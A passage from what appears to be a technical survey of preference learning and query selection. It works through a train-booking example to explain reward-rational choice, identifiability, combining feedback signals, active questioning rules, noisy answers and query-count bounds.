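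*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes much of the information about what people want as leaked, because people reveal it while doing something else. The paper includes the state of a room as an example. If shoes stand in a neat row by the door, somebody probably put them there on purpose. Leaked information takes no extra effort from the person, but the machine has to infer what else they could have done.

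### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues propose a single response model for all these signals, called reward-rational choice. It has two ingredients. The choice set C contains everything the person could have done, including what she did. The grounding function ψ translates each of these actions into something the utility function can score, such as a journey, since a button press has no utility of its own. The probability that she chooses c then follows the Plackett–Luce formula, applied to the grounded actions:

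P(c) = e^(β·u(ψ(c))) / (the sum of e^(β·u(ψ(c′))) over every c′ in C)

If an action could lead to several outcomes, the model uses their average utility.

For a comparison of A and B, the choice set is those two journeys and the grounding leaves them unchanged, so the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the choice set is the whole timetable. With β = 20, the traveller books C 68 percent of the time. If she never made mistakes, booking C would show that no other journey was better, which would rule out all but 44 percent of the weight triangle.

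When the machine is about to book D, she can cancel or do nothing. Doing nothing leads to D. Suppose that cancelling means staying at home, which is worth 0.55 to her. The formula then gives

P(cancel) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20·(0.55 − 0.52))) = 0.65

Even if she makes no mistakes, what the machine can learn from the button press depends on why she is cancelling. If she is rejecting D as in the earlier example, 29 percent of the triangle remains. But if she is cancelling to book a different train, the machine learns only that D isn't her best option, and 80 percent remains. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine can get an unstated choice set wrong and then learn the wrong preferences.

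They don't model rephrasing or giving up, but their treatment of praise and punishment suggests how to. Studies show that people praise or punish a robot according to how its behaviour compares with what they expected. Punishment therefore means that the person would have preferred the expected behaviour. Similarly, a rephrased request could mean that the traveller had hoped for a better reply. Giving up resembles cancelling, since she prefers leaving to carrying on.

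To combine signals, the machine multiplies their probabilities. If there are no mistakes, this gives the usual consistent set. Together, booking C and cancelling D to stay at home leave 11 percent of the triangle. Multiplying is correct only if the errors are independent, but a traveller in a hurry might make both choices carelessly. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of signal she gives is itself a choice. Cancelling when she could have replied "no, B" suggests that cancelling suited her better than a correction.

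### What behaviour can't distinguish

Suppose another traveller has weights of 0.1 for cheapness, 0.1 for speed and 0.8 for comfort. C is the best journey for both her and our usual traveller. If neither makes mistakes, both book C every week, and a machine cannot tell them apart however many of these bookings it sees. When C sells out, the usual traveller takes A, but the comfort-lover takes D. A machine that had given the comfort-lover the usual traveller's weights would book A for her, and she would lose 0.39 in utility.

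*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function partially identifiable if even unlimited data leaves several candidates, and shows exactly which ones remain for several kinds of data.

People's mistakes can help reveal their preferences. With β = 20, the usual traveller books D about 4 percent of the time and the comfort-lover about 40 percent, so a long enough record would distinguish them. Perfect choices would show only which option has the higher utility, but the frequency of mistakes also shows how large the gap is. This works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula.

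In tasks with several steps, some ambiguity remains even then. Suppose a traveller goes from home to a junction and on to the city. The machine assigns a reward to each leg and multiplies the second leg's reward by 0.9, because it comes later. Two reward functions fit her behaviour:

| Reward function | Home to junction | Junction to city | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.52 |
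| Second | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.52 |

Under the first function, she puts up with the ride to the junction in order to reach the city. Under the second, she wants to be at the junction. A transformation called potential shaping turns the first function into the second. It assigns a number to each place, here 1 for the junction and 0 for home and the city. It then changes each leg's reward by adding 0.9 times the number of the place where the leg ends and subtracting the number of the place where it starts.

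Skalse and colleagues prove that neither demonstrations nor comparisons of whole trips can remove this ambiguity, but comparisons of parts of trips can. For example, the machine could ask whether she would ride to the junction if the trip ended there. She would refuse under the first function and accept under the second.

Both functions lead to the same plans on the same network, so it doesn't matter there which one the machine has learned. But suppose the line beyond the junction closes, and the machine treats a trip that ends at the junction as finished. With the second function, it still sends her to the junction, where she is stranded. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if actions have different effects in a new environment, a reward function learned from demonstrations may be essentially arbitrary for those actions. Their result assumes that the reward can depend on where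 an action leads.

They find that if the environment doesn't change, the ambiguity of most kinds of data doesn't stop a machine from finding the best behaviour. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain, for example when a train might run late. The best choice then depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and these comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes.

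All of this assumes that the machine has the right model of how people choose. Skalse and colleagues, citing Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), describe learning from demonstrations as inverting a model of how the person plans. If that model is unknown too, the problem gets much worse. The reward-rational formula, like Bradley–Terry, depends only on the product of β and the utilities, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. A traveller who books C every week might love C and choose well, or hate C and reliably choose the worst train. Her bookings are equally likely under both explanations, so we dismiss the second because of what we already believe about people.

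More ordinary forms of irrationality cause the same problem. If she always books the first train on the list and C happens to be first, the machine can't learn from her bookings how much she values price, speed or comfort. In this case, the machine can detect the habit by changing the order of the list.

### Learning from follow-up messages

People often react to a chatbot's last answer in their next message. They might write "not again", rephrase the request, or move on to the next one. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, argue that a language model can recognise such reactions even when it is bad at the task itself, much as a bystander can hear that a customer is annoyed without knowing what she ordered.

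They tested this with a game. A person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes, and the person has to get the model to select three to five of them by describing them in words. The model selects or deselects shapes after each message, and the game fails after 20 turns. Chen and colleagues gave a small model, IDEFICS2-8B, a little initial training and then repeated three steps:

1. The model plays about 330 games with paid online workers.
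2. The original version of the model reads the conversations and labels each move as good or bad according to the person's later messages.
3. The researchers retrain the playing model on the moves labelled good, from this round and all earlier ones.

Over six rounds, the success rate rose from 31 to 82 percent, and the average length of a game fell from 8.9 turns to 6.7. Players might have learned to give better descriptions, so the researchers also brought back the first version of the model in the last round. It succeeded in 33 percent of its games, so most of the improvement came from training. Pairs of people succeeded in 100 percent of theirs.

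Frustration contributed to this result only by keeping bad moves out of the training data, since the best system discarded every move labelled bad. Versions that also learned from the bad moves did worse overall. Chen and colleagues explain that rejecting one move gives the model little information about which of the many others would have been right.

The labels were reliable in this game. When the model labelled a move good, human annotators judged the person's reaction positive or neutral more than 90 percent of the time. But the players had been told which shapes to aim for, so they had good reason to object to a wrong selection. A traveller may move on because she is satisfied or because she has stopped expecting a good answer, and a system that counts both as approval will reinforce its own failures. Chen and colleagues also chose not to use a game ending early as a signal, so the experiment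 doesn't show what a machine could learn from people giving up.

*Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at about the same time, used similar cues to filter a large collection of existing conversations. It covers many subjects, but Chen and colleagues point out that the model it improved was not the one in the conversations. Their study complements it by showing a model learning from its own conversations over several weeks.

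### Which kind of signal narrows preferences most

The machine learns more from a single demonstration than from a single comparison, but it can eventually learn more from comparisons. If the traveller makes no mistakes, watching her book once from the full timetable rules out all but 30 percent of the weight triangle on average. A single comparison leaves at least 50 percent on average, because it has only two possible answers. But she picks C every time she books from the same timetable, so 44 percent of the triangle remains however often she books. Asking her to compare every pair of journeys reduces this to 5 percent.

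*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the second half of this pattern, assuming a linear reward function, a teacher who makes no errors and unlimited signals in one environment. Under these assumptions, comparisons leave a smaller set of consistent reward functions than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do.

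The result depends on which behaviours each kind of signal can relate to each other:

| Kind of signal | What it shows to be better | What it shows to be worse |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | any behaviour | any other behaviour |
| Demonstration | the best behaviour from some starting point | another behaviour from the same starting point |
| Correction | an improved behaviour | the robot's behaviour from the same starting point |
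| Emergency stop | halting partway | carrying on with the same behaviour |

Comparisons can cover every pair, including all the pairs that the other signals cover, so they can't leave a larger set. To prove that they leave a strictly smaller one, Larian and colleagues assume that at least one comparison adds something the other kind of signal doesn't already imply, which nearly amounts to assuming the result.

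For corrections, the assumption requires at least two starting points. If every behaviour starts in the same place, unlimited corrections can relate any two behaviours, so they are exactly as informative as comparisons. Comparisons are therefore more informative only because they can relate behaviours with different starting points, such as taking a slow train from Paris and taking a crowded one from Lyon. People rarely face such choices, and the proof doesn't cover whether they could answer reliably.

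With only five signals of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest consistent set in a simulated grid and emergency stops the largest. The test counts a demonstration as one signal even though it contains a choice at every step, so the result doesn't show that a machine learns more from demonstrations per minute of a person's time. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with 50 reward functions. Demonstrations were the best signals to request at first, and comparisons became better once the machine needed to refine its estimate.

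Random comparisons can also be a poor choice. In one of Larian's tests, a robot had to avoid lava, and it learned more from being stopped than from randomly chosen comparisons. People stop a robot when it is about to enter the lava, but two random routes seldom differ in whether they touch it.

Changing the environment can help more than collecting more signals in the same one. If C sells out and the traveller books A, the share of the triangle that fits her behaviour falls from 44 to 12 percent. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited signals in one environment can leave ambiguity that a second environment would resolve. Their algorithm picks the most informative environments, then the signals to give in each. In tests on simulated grids, the reward functions learned from these signals led to no regret in held-out grids, whatever kind of signal was used. Randomly chosen signals did worse.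 However, the algorithm needs the true reward function to choose the signals, so a machine that is trying to discover someone's preferences can't use it directly.

### Filling each other's gaps

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. A neural network estimates the reward for each step and how uncertain that estimate is. Each kind of signal has its own response model, so the designer doesn't have to set by hand how much a demonstration counts relative to a rating.

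Their model of stopping is richer than a choice between cancelling and doing nothing, because it takes timing into account. If the person hasn't stopped the machine yet, the probability that she does so at the next step is

1 − e^(−λ·M)

M is the sum of how much worse each action so far was than the best one available, with older mistakes counting for less. λ measures how strict she is. When λ = 1, she has a 39 percent chance of stopping the machine if M is 0.5 and a 63 percent chance if M is 1.

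Baur and colleagues tested the method entirely with simulated people. In a grid where an agent has to reach a goal, each kind of signal left a different gap:

- Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the route shown, but little information about the rest of the grid.
- Comparisons covered more of the grid, but could overvalue places that good routes merely pass through.
- Ratings identified the goal, but said little about its surroundings.
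- Stops marked the places to avoid, but gave little guidance on where to go.

The reward function learned from all the signals together closely matched the true one. To see whether this led to better behaviour, the researchers trained an agent on each learned reward function and scored it on a scale where 0 was acting at random and 100 was the performance of an agent trained on the true rewards. In the first test, the combination received all the signals given to the four separate methods. In the second, every method received 64 signals in total, and an automatic search chose how to divide them among the kinds of signal.

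| Grid | Best single kind, first test | All four, first test | Best single kind, 64 signals | Best pair, 64 signals | All four, 64 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Sparse | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |

The first test shows that extra kinds of signal help when added to what the machine already has. Leaked information is often such an addition, because people provide it anyway. The second test does not support dividing a fixed budget between all four kinds. The best pair beat the full combination on every grid, and the best single kind beat it on two of the three. The best pair was demonstrations and ratings on the cliff and sparse grids, and comparisons and ratings on the trap grid. The search could have given nearly all 64 signals to the best pair, so the full combination may have scored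 lower partly because the search failed to find a good division.

Combining more kinds of signal doesn't always help. In the first test on a simulated spacecraft landing, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, while all four kinds of signal together scored 93.5.

Combining signals also protected against some bad data. Baur and colleagues made one kind of signal much noisier than the method assumed, or changed how readily the simulated person stopped the agent. On the cliff and sparse grids, the combination kept at least 90 percent of its score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable. With unreliable demonstrations, it kept only 38 percent on the cliff grid and 50 percent on the sparse one. The method assumed a near-perfect demonstrator, so it gave so much weight to almost random behaviour that the other three kinds of signal could not correct for it.

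## Protocols for choosing questions

A machine that can learn from many kinds of signal still has to decide what to ask next. Its protocol has to fix five things:

- Who moves first. The machine can start with a question, or it can propose a journey and ask only if the traveller isn't satisfied.
- Which queries are allowed. A booking site might allow "A or B?" but not "How much does comfort matter to you, from 0 to 1?"
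- Whether refusal is an answer. If she skips a question, the machine can learn from that, ignore it or end the exchange.
- What each query costs. The simplest protocols count questions, while the ranking study described earlier counted seconds.
- When to stop. The machine can stop when it is sure enough, when further questions aren't worth her time, or when she leaves.

### Four rules for the next question

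In incremental elicitation, the machine chooses each question in the light of the answers so far. Four rules for choosing it are common.

Halving keeps the consistent set W as small as possible whatever the traveller answers. If W_r is the part of W that remains after answer r, the machine picks the question that minimises

max over r of area(W_r) / area(W)

Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes a version for robots that picks the question whose less helpful answer removes the most volume. A simulated car drove erratically before it received any answers, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

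Information gain also takes her mistakes into account. The machine maximises

H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

H measures uncertainty in bits and is 0 for a certain answer. The first term is the machine's uncertainty about what she will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if her weights w were known, because she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the machine asks her to choose between two identical trains. Both terms are 1 bit, so the machine would learn nothing from her answer, although a rule that looked only for evenly split answers would rate the question highly. The best questions under the two-term rule are those the person can answer clearly but whose answers the machine is unsure of.

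Expected value of information (EVOI) measures how much the answer should improve the booking:

EVOI = sum over r of P(r) · max over x of E[u(x), given r] − max over x of E[u(x)]

Here x is the journey the machine books, and E is the average over the weights it considers possible. The method for training language models to ask questions, described earlier, calculates the value of a question in the same way.

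Minimax regret looks at the worst case instead of the average. The largest possible regret of booking x is

MR(x, W) = max over w in W and journeys y of (u_w(y) − u_w(x))

The machine books the journey with the smallest MR. It asks the question that would make the smallest MR as low as possible if the user gave the less helpful answer. Before any questions, MR is 0.3 for C, 0.5 for B, and 0.7 for A and D.

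The table applies the rules to all six comparisons of the four journeys, starting from the full weight triangle. The fourth column uses the Bradley–Terry model with β = 20, and the other columns assume that the traveller makes no mistakes.

| Question | Chance of each answer | Bits gained, no mistakes | Bits gained, with mistakes | Expected rise in utility | Largest possible regret after the worse answer |
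|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 35% / 65% | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| A or C? | 16% / 84% | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| A or D? | 31% / 69% | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| B or C? | 26% / 74% | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.026 | 0.30 |
| B or D? | 47% / 53% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C or D? | 67% / 33% | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.022 | 0.30 |

Halving picks "B or D?", EVOI picks "B or C?", and minimax regret picks "A or D?". Information gain picks "B or D?" if she makes no mistakes and "A or D?" if she does.

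### Why the rules disagree

"A or B?" and "C or D?" yield almost the same number of bits, but "C or D?" raises the traveller's expected utility by more than four times as much. If the machine asks nothing, it books C. If it asks "A or B?" and she says A, it still books C. If she says B, it switches to D, whose average utility over the remaining weights is only 0.007 higher than C's. If it asks "C or D?" instead, she has a one in three chance of saying D, in which case the machine switches to D for an average gain of 0.067. The expected gain from asking "C or D?" is therefore a third of 0.067, or about 0.022.

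The question "B or D?" is the extreme case. It splits the triangle almost in half, but C has the highest average utility in both halves. The machine learns something about her weights, but it books C today whatever she says.

That knowledge may become useful later. If C sells out, the question "B or D?" becomes worth 0.038. Using EVOI therefore requires assuming which options will be available. That is reasonable for a site that sells one ticket, but a personal assistant that will book trains for years has more reason to learn the weights themselves, so information gain suits it better.

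Under minimax regret, the best question is "A or D?" because either answer rules out one of C's two worst cases. C is 0.3 worse than A for a traveller who cares only about price, and 0.3 worse than B for one who cares only about speed. The answer "A" rules out the speed-only traveller, and "D" rules out the price-only one. Each of the other five questions has an answer that lowers the worst-case regret by less. But travellers who care only about price or speed are rare if all weights are equally likely, so the question does little for average utility.

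A question loses the most information to mistakes when its two options are close. B and D never differ by more than 0.4, so the traveller would often pick the wrong one, and the question would lose more than half its bits. A and D can differ by up to 0.7. Halving ignores how far apart the options are, so it tends to waste questions on close pairs.

EVOI and information gain both require a response model and a prior over the traveller's weights. Minimax regret requires no prior, which helps when a designer has no data on earlier travellers, but like halving, it treats every answer as correct.

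### What a wrong answer does

Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, measured how much this matters. They simulated people who chose among 1,000 options scored on three to six criteria and gave a wrong answer 10 percent of the time. They compared minimax regret and a Bayesian method based on the value of information with a method of their own, which works as follows:

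1. The machine draws 4,000 weight vectors at random.
2. After each answer, it counts how many of the answers so far contradict each vector.
3. It keeps the vectors whose count is within two of the lowest.
4. If all the vectors it keeps have the same best option, it recommends that option. Otherwise, it asks her to compare two options that are each best for some of them.

In a quick version of the method, the machine asks about the options that are best for the most vectors. In a slower version, it looks for the question that would split the vectors most evenly.

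| Method | Questions, 3 criteria | Best option found, 3 criteria | Questions, 6 criteria | Best option found, 6 criteria | Seconds of computing per question, 6 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 4.6 | 60% | 16.7 | 28% | 3.7 |
| Bayesian, value of information | 12.1 | 97% | 35.9 | 100% | 5.5 |
| Counting contradictions, quick | 10.7 | 100% | 35.9 | 100% | 0.04 |
| Counting contradictions, even split | 11.6 | 100% | 28.4 | 100% | 4.8 |

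Minimax regret used the fewest questions because it treated every answer as correct. At a 10 percent error rate, the chance that all answers are correct is about 62 percent for 4.6 answers and about 17 percent for 16.7. Its success rates are fairly close to these figures, so a single wrong answer seems usually to have been enough to make a run fail.

The comparison is slightly unfair to minimax regret because it counts only how often a method found the very best option, and a method that aims for low regret may have found a close second. The simulated people were also as likely to make a mistake on an easy question as on a close one, which real people probably aren't. Even so, plain minimax regret is a poor choice for answers from careless users. Counting contradictions fixes the problem with little computation, and the quick version takes a few hundredths of a second per question.

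For language models, even approximate versions of these rules are hard to compute, because the reward depends on billions of parameters. Stanford describes a shortcut that treats only the model's last layer as unknown. Let x be the difference between two responses in that layer, p the predicted chance that the person prefers the first response, and Σ a matrix recording the current uncertainty. The machine then asks about the pair with the highest value of

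log(1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀΣx)

This favours questions whose options seem about equally good but differ in a direction the machine hasn't learned much about. A question much like the last one scores low, because the last answer already shrank Σ in that direction.

### Asking about small parts of a large structure

When the person is correcting something large, such as a family tree of species, the machine has to choose which part to show. Dasgupta and Luby's machine chose at random. *Structural query-by-committee* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2018) uses disagreement between possible structures to make a better choice.

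Suppose the structure is a ranking of the four journeys and a snapshot shows three of them, so it contains three pairs. The machine has a probability for each of the 24 rankings. Each round goes as follows:

1. It draws one ranking at random, according to these probabilities, to show to the traveller.
2. It picks a snapshot at random and draws two more rankings, which form the "committee".
3. It works out the fraction of pairs in the snapshot on which the two rankings disagree, and uses the snapshot with that probability. Otherwise, it goes back to step 2.
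4. It shows her how the ranking from step 1 orders the three journeys, and she confirms or corrects at least one pair.
5. It multiplies the probability of every ranking that contradicts her by e^(−b), where b sets how much the machine trusts her, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

If the committee consists of the rankings (C, A, B, D) and (A, B, C, D), the two disagree on two of the three pairs among A, B and C, so the machine uses the snapshot of A, B and C with probability 2/3. The rankings agree on every pair among A, B and D, so the machine rejects that snapshot and draws again.

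In the older method, query-by-committee, the machine asked a question whenever the two hypotheses gave different answers. This works for yes-or-no labels, but two large structures nearly always differ in some detail, even when the machine has almost finished learning. Using the fraction of disagreement to decide whether to ask avoids many questions about minor differences.

The rule also guarantees some progress. If two randomly drawn rankings disagree about a pair with probability 0.4, either answer she gives will contradict rankings that together have at least 20 percent of the probability.

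Dasgupta and Tosh prove that the probability of the true structure approaches 1 as the rounds continue, if there are finitely many structures and the true one starts with a probability above zero. They assume that the person is more likely to give her correct answer to any small question than to give any particular wrong one, by some margin λ. They also assume that when a snapshot contains a mistake, she corrects a mistake at least some fixed fraction of the time.

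The first assumption is weak. With eleven possible answers, it holds even if she is right only 10 percent of the time, as long as she gives each wrong answer 9 percent of the time. But the proof requires b to be at most λ/2, which is 0.005 here, so each answer would reduce the weight of the structures that contradict it by only half a percent, and learning would be impractically slow. The first assumption excludes someone who usually makes the same mistake, and the second excludes the traveller who never looks at the difficult faults.

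In experiments on grouping data into clusters, a program gave one random correction to each snapshot of ten items. On a dataset of iris flowers, the method found the intended clusters after a few rounds, although the machine's starting assumptions favoured other groupings. Its advantage over a comparison method, which received feedback on random pairs of items, may have come partly from being told about mistakes rather than from choosing the snapshots well. A separate test with ordinary labels better isolates the effect of choosing questions. In that test, labelling 1,250 chosen handwritten digits led to the same error rate as labelling 2,500 random ones.

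### Showing only a few attributes at a time

Options can also be too large to show. A real timetable might describe each train by 100 attributes, most of which the traveller doesn't care about. Asking her to tick the ones that matter means making her read the whole list. Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, present a method, FHDR, that finds these attributes through comparisons with at most seven attributes on screen:

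1. The machine divides the 100 attributes into 15 blocks. For each block, it shows two real trains described only by those attributes. She picks the better one or says that none of these attributes matters, in which case the machine drops the whole block. If three attributes matter to her, at most 21 are left.
2. It tests smaller groups of the remaining attributes and keeps splitting any group that matters until it has isolated one attribute. It can skip some of these questions. If a group of four matters and she says that two of them don't, the other two must include one that does. This stage takes at most 17 questions.
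3. It asks her to compare trains on the attributes that are left, until one train is the best for all the weights that fit her answers.

In simulations with 100,000 options and 100 attributes, of which three mattered, this took about 34 questions. An older method for estimating all the weights needed about 1,100.

The saving depends on the assumption that at most five attributes matter. Liao and colleagues asked 30 people which attributes they considered when comparing cars, houses and basketball players, and more than 80 percent named five or fewer. This supports the assumption, but people may still give some weight to attributes they didn't name. A car buyer, for example, may not think of safety until they see a car without airbags.

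The method also assumes that answers are free of errors. If the traveller wrongly answers "none of these matters", the machine never shows that block again, and any important attribute in it is lost. If three important attributes are in different blocks and she has a 10 percent chance of overlooking each, she has a 27 percent chance of losing at least one in the first stage. Asking her to confirm a few dropped blocks at the end would be an obvious safeguard. Liao and colleagues leave error tolerance to future work.

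She is also supposed to treat all hidden attributes as equal. This may be hard, because a sensible traveller will suspect that a train with wider seats costs more.

The same 30 people tried the method on cars and compared it with one that began by making them select two to seven attributes. On average, they rated the first method's way of asking 7.1 and the other's 6.4. Eighteen preferred the car the first method recommended, and eight preferred the other's choice. So people seem happy to answer more questions if each is small.

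### Questions that can do harm

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposes dialogic reinforcement learning, which allows for questions that do damage, whereas in the methods so far a bad question wastes time at worst. The AI should learn to act as well as possible by the user's own standards, given what the user knows and believes. It learns those beliefs, including beliefs about values, through a dialogue.

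Kosoy poses a simplified version as an open mathematical problem. In each round, the machine either takes an action or asks a question. An action earns a reward between 0 and 1 and ends the game. A question is an annotated query, which means that a query with a fixed formal meaning comes with an annotation, such as an explanation in ordinary words. The same query can have three different results, depending on the annotation:

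- If the annotated query is good, the user replies with a number, her expected value for whatever the query is about.
- If it is bad, she can't answer and the machine receives nothing.
- If it is ugly, the game ends with a reward of zero.

The machine starts with a list of hypotheses about the user's beliefs and a probability for each. Each hypothesis describes what she might believe about the rewards and about which annotated queries are good, bad or ugly.

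A tiny version has two equally likely travellers and three trains:

| Traveller | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hurried | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Without asking, the machine does best by booking B, which scores 0.65 on average. If it knew which traveller it was serving, it would score 0.9. The query "How good would journey A be?" identifies the traveller, since one would answer 0.9 and the other 0.2.

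Suppose a short wording of this query is harmless, but only the hurried traveller understands it. If the machine receives 0.2, it books B. Receiving no answer is just as informative, because it means the traveller is thrifty, so the machine books A.

Suppose that neither traveller understands the short wording. Both understand a longer one, but it has a 10 percent chance of being ugly, perhaps because the explanation leads her to agree to something she would regret. Asking earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average, which is still better than 0.65. The machine should ask as long as that risk is below about 28 percent.

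As this last step shows, the machine's choice depends heavily on the reward assigned to "ugly". A reward of zero treats harm as no worse than a very bad train, so the machine will accept some risk of harm to get a better booking. If a question could do lasting damage, the designer would have to scale the rewards so that ordinary bookings all lie close to 1, or forbid the risk outright.

Kosoy asks for algorithms that use few queries and earn nearly as much reward as the machine could if it knew the right hypothesis, and for proofs that no algorithm can beat certain limits. She doesn't prove either kind of bound, but suggests starting with the simplest nontrivial version of the problem. The first bounds could depend on the number of actions, queries and hypotheses, and later ones on finer measures like the VC dimension.

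A positive result needs some assumption about safe questions, for instance that the machine can recognise at least one harmless wording from the start. Suppose the query has ten possible wordings, one good and nine ugly, and the machine can't tell which is which. A random wording earns 0.09 on average, so the machine should book B without asking. It then earns 0.25 less than the 0.9 it could earn with full knowledge, and allowing it more questions doesn't help.

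The simplified game also requires the user to report an exact expected value, which resembles the questions about gambles that most people can't answer without help. And it assumes she has one fixed set of beliefs. Kosoy separately considers fickle users, who change their minds in ways that no standard model of learning captures, and proposes treating this as a game in which the user at each point in the history is a different player with her own beliefs and goals.

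### When to stop

Each common stopping rule offers a different guarantee, and the guarantee depends on assumptions that the machine can't fully check.

| The machine stops when | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One option is best for every weight vector in the consistent set | It is her best option | Correct answers and the right form of utility function |
| Some option's largest possible regret is below a limit | Booking it loses less than the limit | The same |
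| The expected loss is below a limit | The average loss over many such decisions is below the limit | The right prior and response model |
| No question is worth its cost | No single further question would pay for itself | The same |

Suppose the machine uses minimax regret with a limit of 0.1. It asks "A or D?" and the traveller says A. Journey A now has the lowest maximum regret, but at 0.17 this is above the limit, so the machine continues. Continuing helps her, because A is in fact 0.07 worse for her than her best journey. The machine asks "A or C?" and she says C. The maximum regret of booking C is now 0.07, which is within the limit, so the machine stops. Proving that C is her best journey would take one more question, "B or C?"

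Stopping when no single question is worth asking can end the exchange too early, because questions can be more useful together than apart. "A or B?" is worth 0.005 alone and "B or D?" is worth nothing, but together they are worth 0.036, because in many cases they reveal which of the three journeys A, B and D she likes best. If these were the only questions allowed and 0.01 were deducted for each one asked, a machine that looked one question ahead would ask neither, although asking both would leave her 0.016 better off. Looking further ahead solves this, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly with each extra question.

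When answers may be wrong, no finite number of them can prove which option is best. With four criteria and 10,000 weight vectors, Escamocher and colleagues found that counting the answers each vector contradicted led to the best option in every run when up to 15 percent of answers were wrong. This fell to 94 percent of runs at an error rate of 20 percent and 88 percent at 25 percent. Keeping vectors with counts further above the lowest would make the method safer but would take more questions. The designer therefore has to guess before the first question how often people will answer wrongly, or estimate it along the way, for example by repeating a question in a different form.

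People also stop whenever they like, and a protocol needs a sensible recommendation ready when they do. FHDR offers a list of options, 30 by default, if the person leaves before its third stage, and a single option after that. How good the early list is depends on the data. On artificial data, lists of 20 options made without any answers had an average regret ratio of 0.143, where the regret ratio is

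1 − (utility of the best option on the list) / (utility of the best option overall)

Random lists scored 0.148, so the method was hardly better than chance. On data about basketball players, though, its regret ratio was about a tenth that of random lists. A designer who expects people to leave after two or three questions should test the recommendation at that point, even if the protocol is guaranteed to find the best option after thirty.

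## How many questions and how much computation are needed

However well a machine chooses its questions, there is a minimum number it has to ask. Suppose each question has k possible answers. After q questions there are at most k^q different sequences of answers, and if two people with different preferences give the same sequence, the machine can't tell them apart. To distinguish N possible preferences, it therefore needs k^q to be at least N, which means

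q ≥ log N / log k

By the counting bound, a machine that asks for comparisons may need five of them to find the traveller's ranking of the four journeys, because there are 24 possible rankings and log₂ 24 is about 4.6. If the traveller's utility is linear, only 15 of those rankings occur in the weight triangle, and the bound falls to four.

A machine reaches the counting bound only if each answer splits the remaining possibilities about evenly. If it can only name an option and ask "is this your favourite?", each "no" rules out one candidate. Finding the favourite among 1,000 options can then take 999 questions, although the bound is ten. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) proves a lower bound for the more general case, in which one answer can rule out many candidates.

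The guarantees in earlier sections for learning CP-nets bound the number of questions, but those for feature feedback bound the number of mistakes, and the one for coactive learning bounds lost utility. A machine can make few mistakes or lose little utility without ever identifying a person's preferences exactly.

### Ranking a thousand journeys

The number of ways to rank 1,000 journeys has a base-2 logarithm of about 8,529.4, so a machine that knows nothing about the journeys needs at least 8,530 yes-or-no answers to learn a person's full ranking. A simple sorting method needs at most 8,977 comparisons. It compares each new journey with the middle one of those already ranked, then with the middle one of the half where it belongs, and so on. At 2.8 seconds per comparison, the average in the magazine-cover study, 8,530 answers would take more than six and a half hours. If one answer in ten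 is wrong at random, the minimum rises to about 16,000 answers.

Features greatly reduce these numbers. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) treats options as points in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature. The person has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. Linear utility functions also fit this model. Each comparison shows which side of a boundary her ideal point is on, much as in the weight triangle. Together, the boundaries divide the space into cells, one for each possible ranking.

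For n options with d features, the number of cells grows roughly as n^(2d), far more slowly than the number of conceivable rankings. With 1,000 journeys and three features there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ cells, so the counting bound is 55 comparisons instead of 8,530. The bound grows in proportion to d log n.

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes close to this bound on average:

1. The machine puts the options in random order and adds them to the ranking one at a time.
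2. It considers comparing the new option with each earlier one.
3. It asks the person only if her earlier answers leave the result open. Otherwise it fills in the answer itself.

Once k options have been ranked, the cell that contains her ideal point is usually small, and the probability that a new comparison cuts through it is roughly proportional to d/k². The next option can be compared with k others, so it takes a number of questions proportional to d/k. The hundredth option therefore takes about a tenth as many questions as the tenth. Adding this up over all n options gives a total proportional to d log n.

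Choosing the questions one by one is essential. With three features, a machine that picked comparisons at random would have to ask about some 79 percent of all 499,500 pairs to have an even chance of identifying the ranking.

The average assumes that every possible ranking is equally likely. In the worst case, the algorithm may need n − 1 questions even with two features, because some arrangements of options produce a cell with n − 1 sides, each of which the machine has to check. Jamieson and Nowak consider such arrangements unrepresentative. In their simulations with 100 options and up to 100 features, the algorithm never needed more than twice the counting bound.

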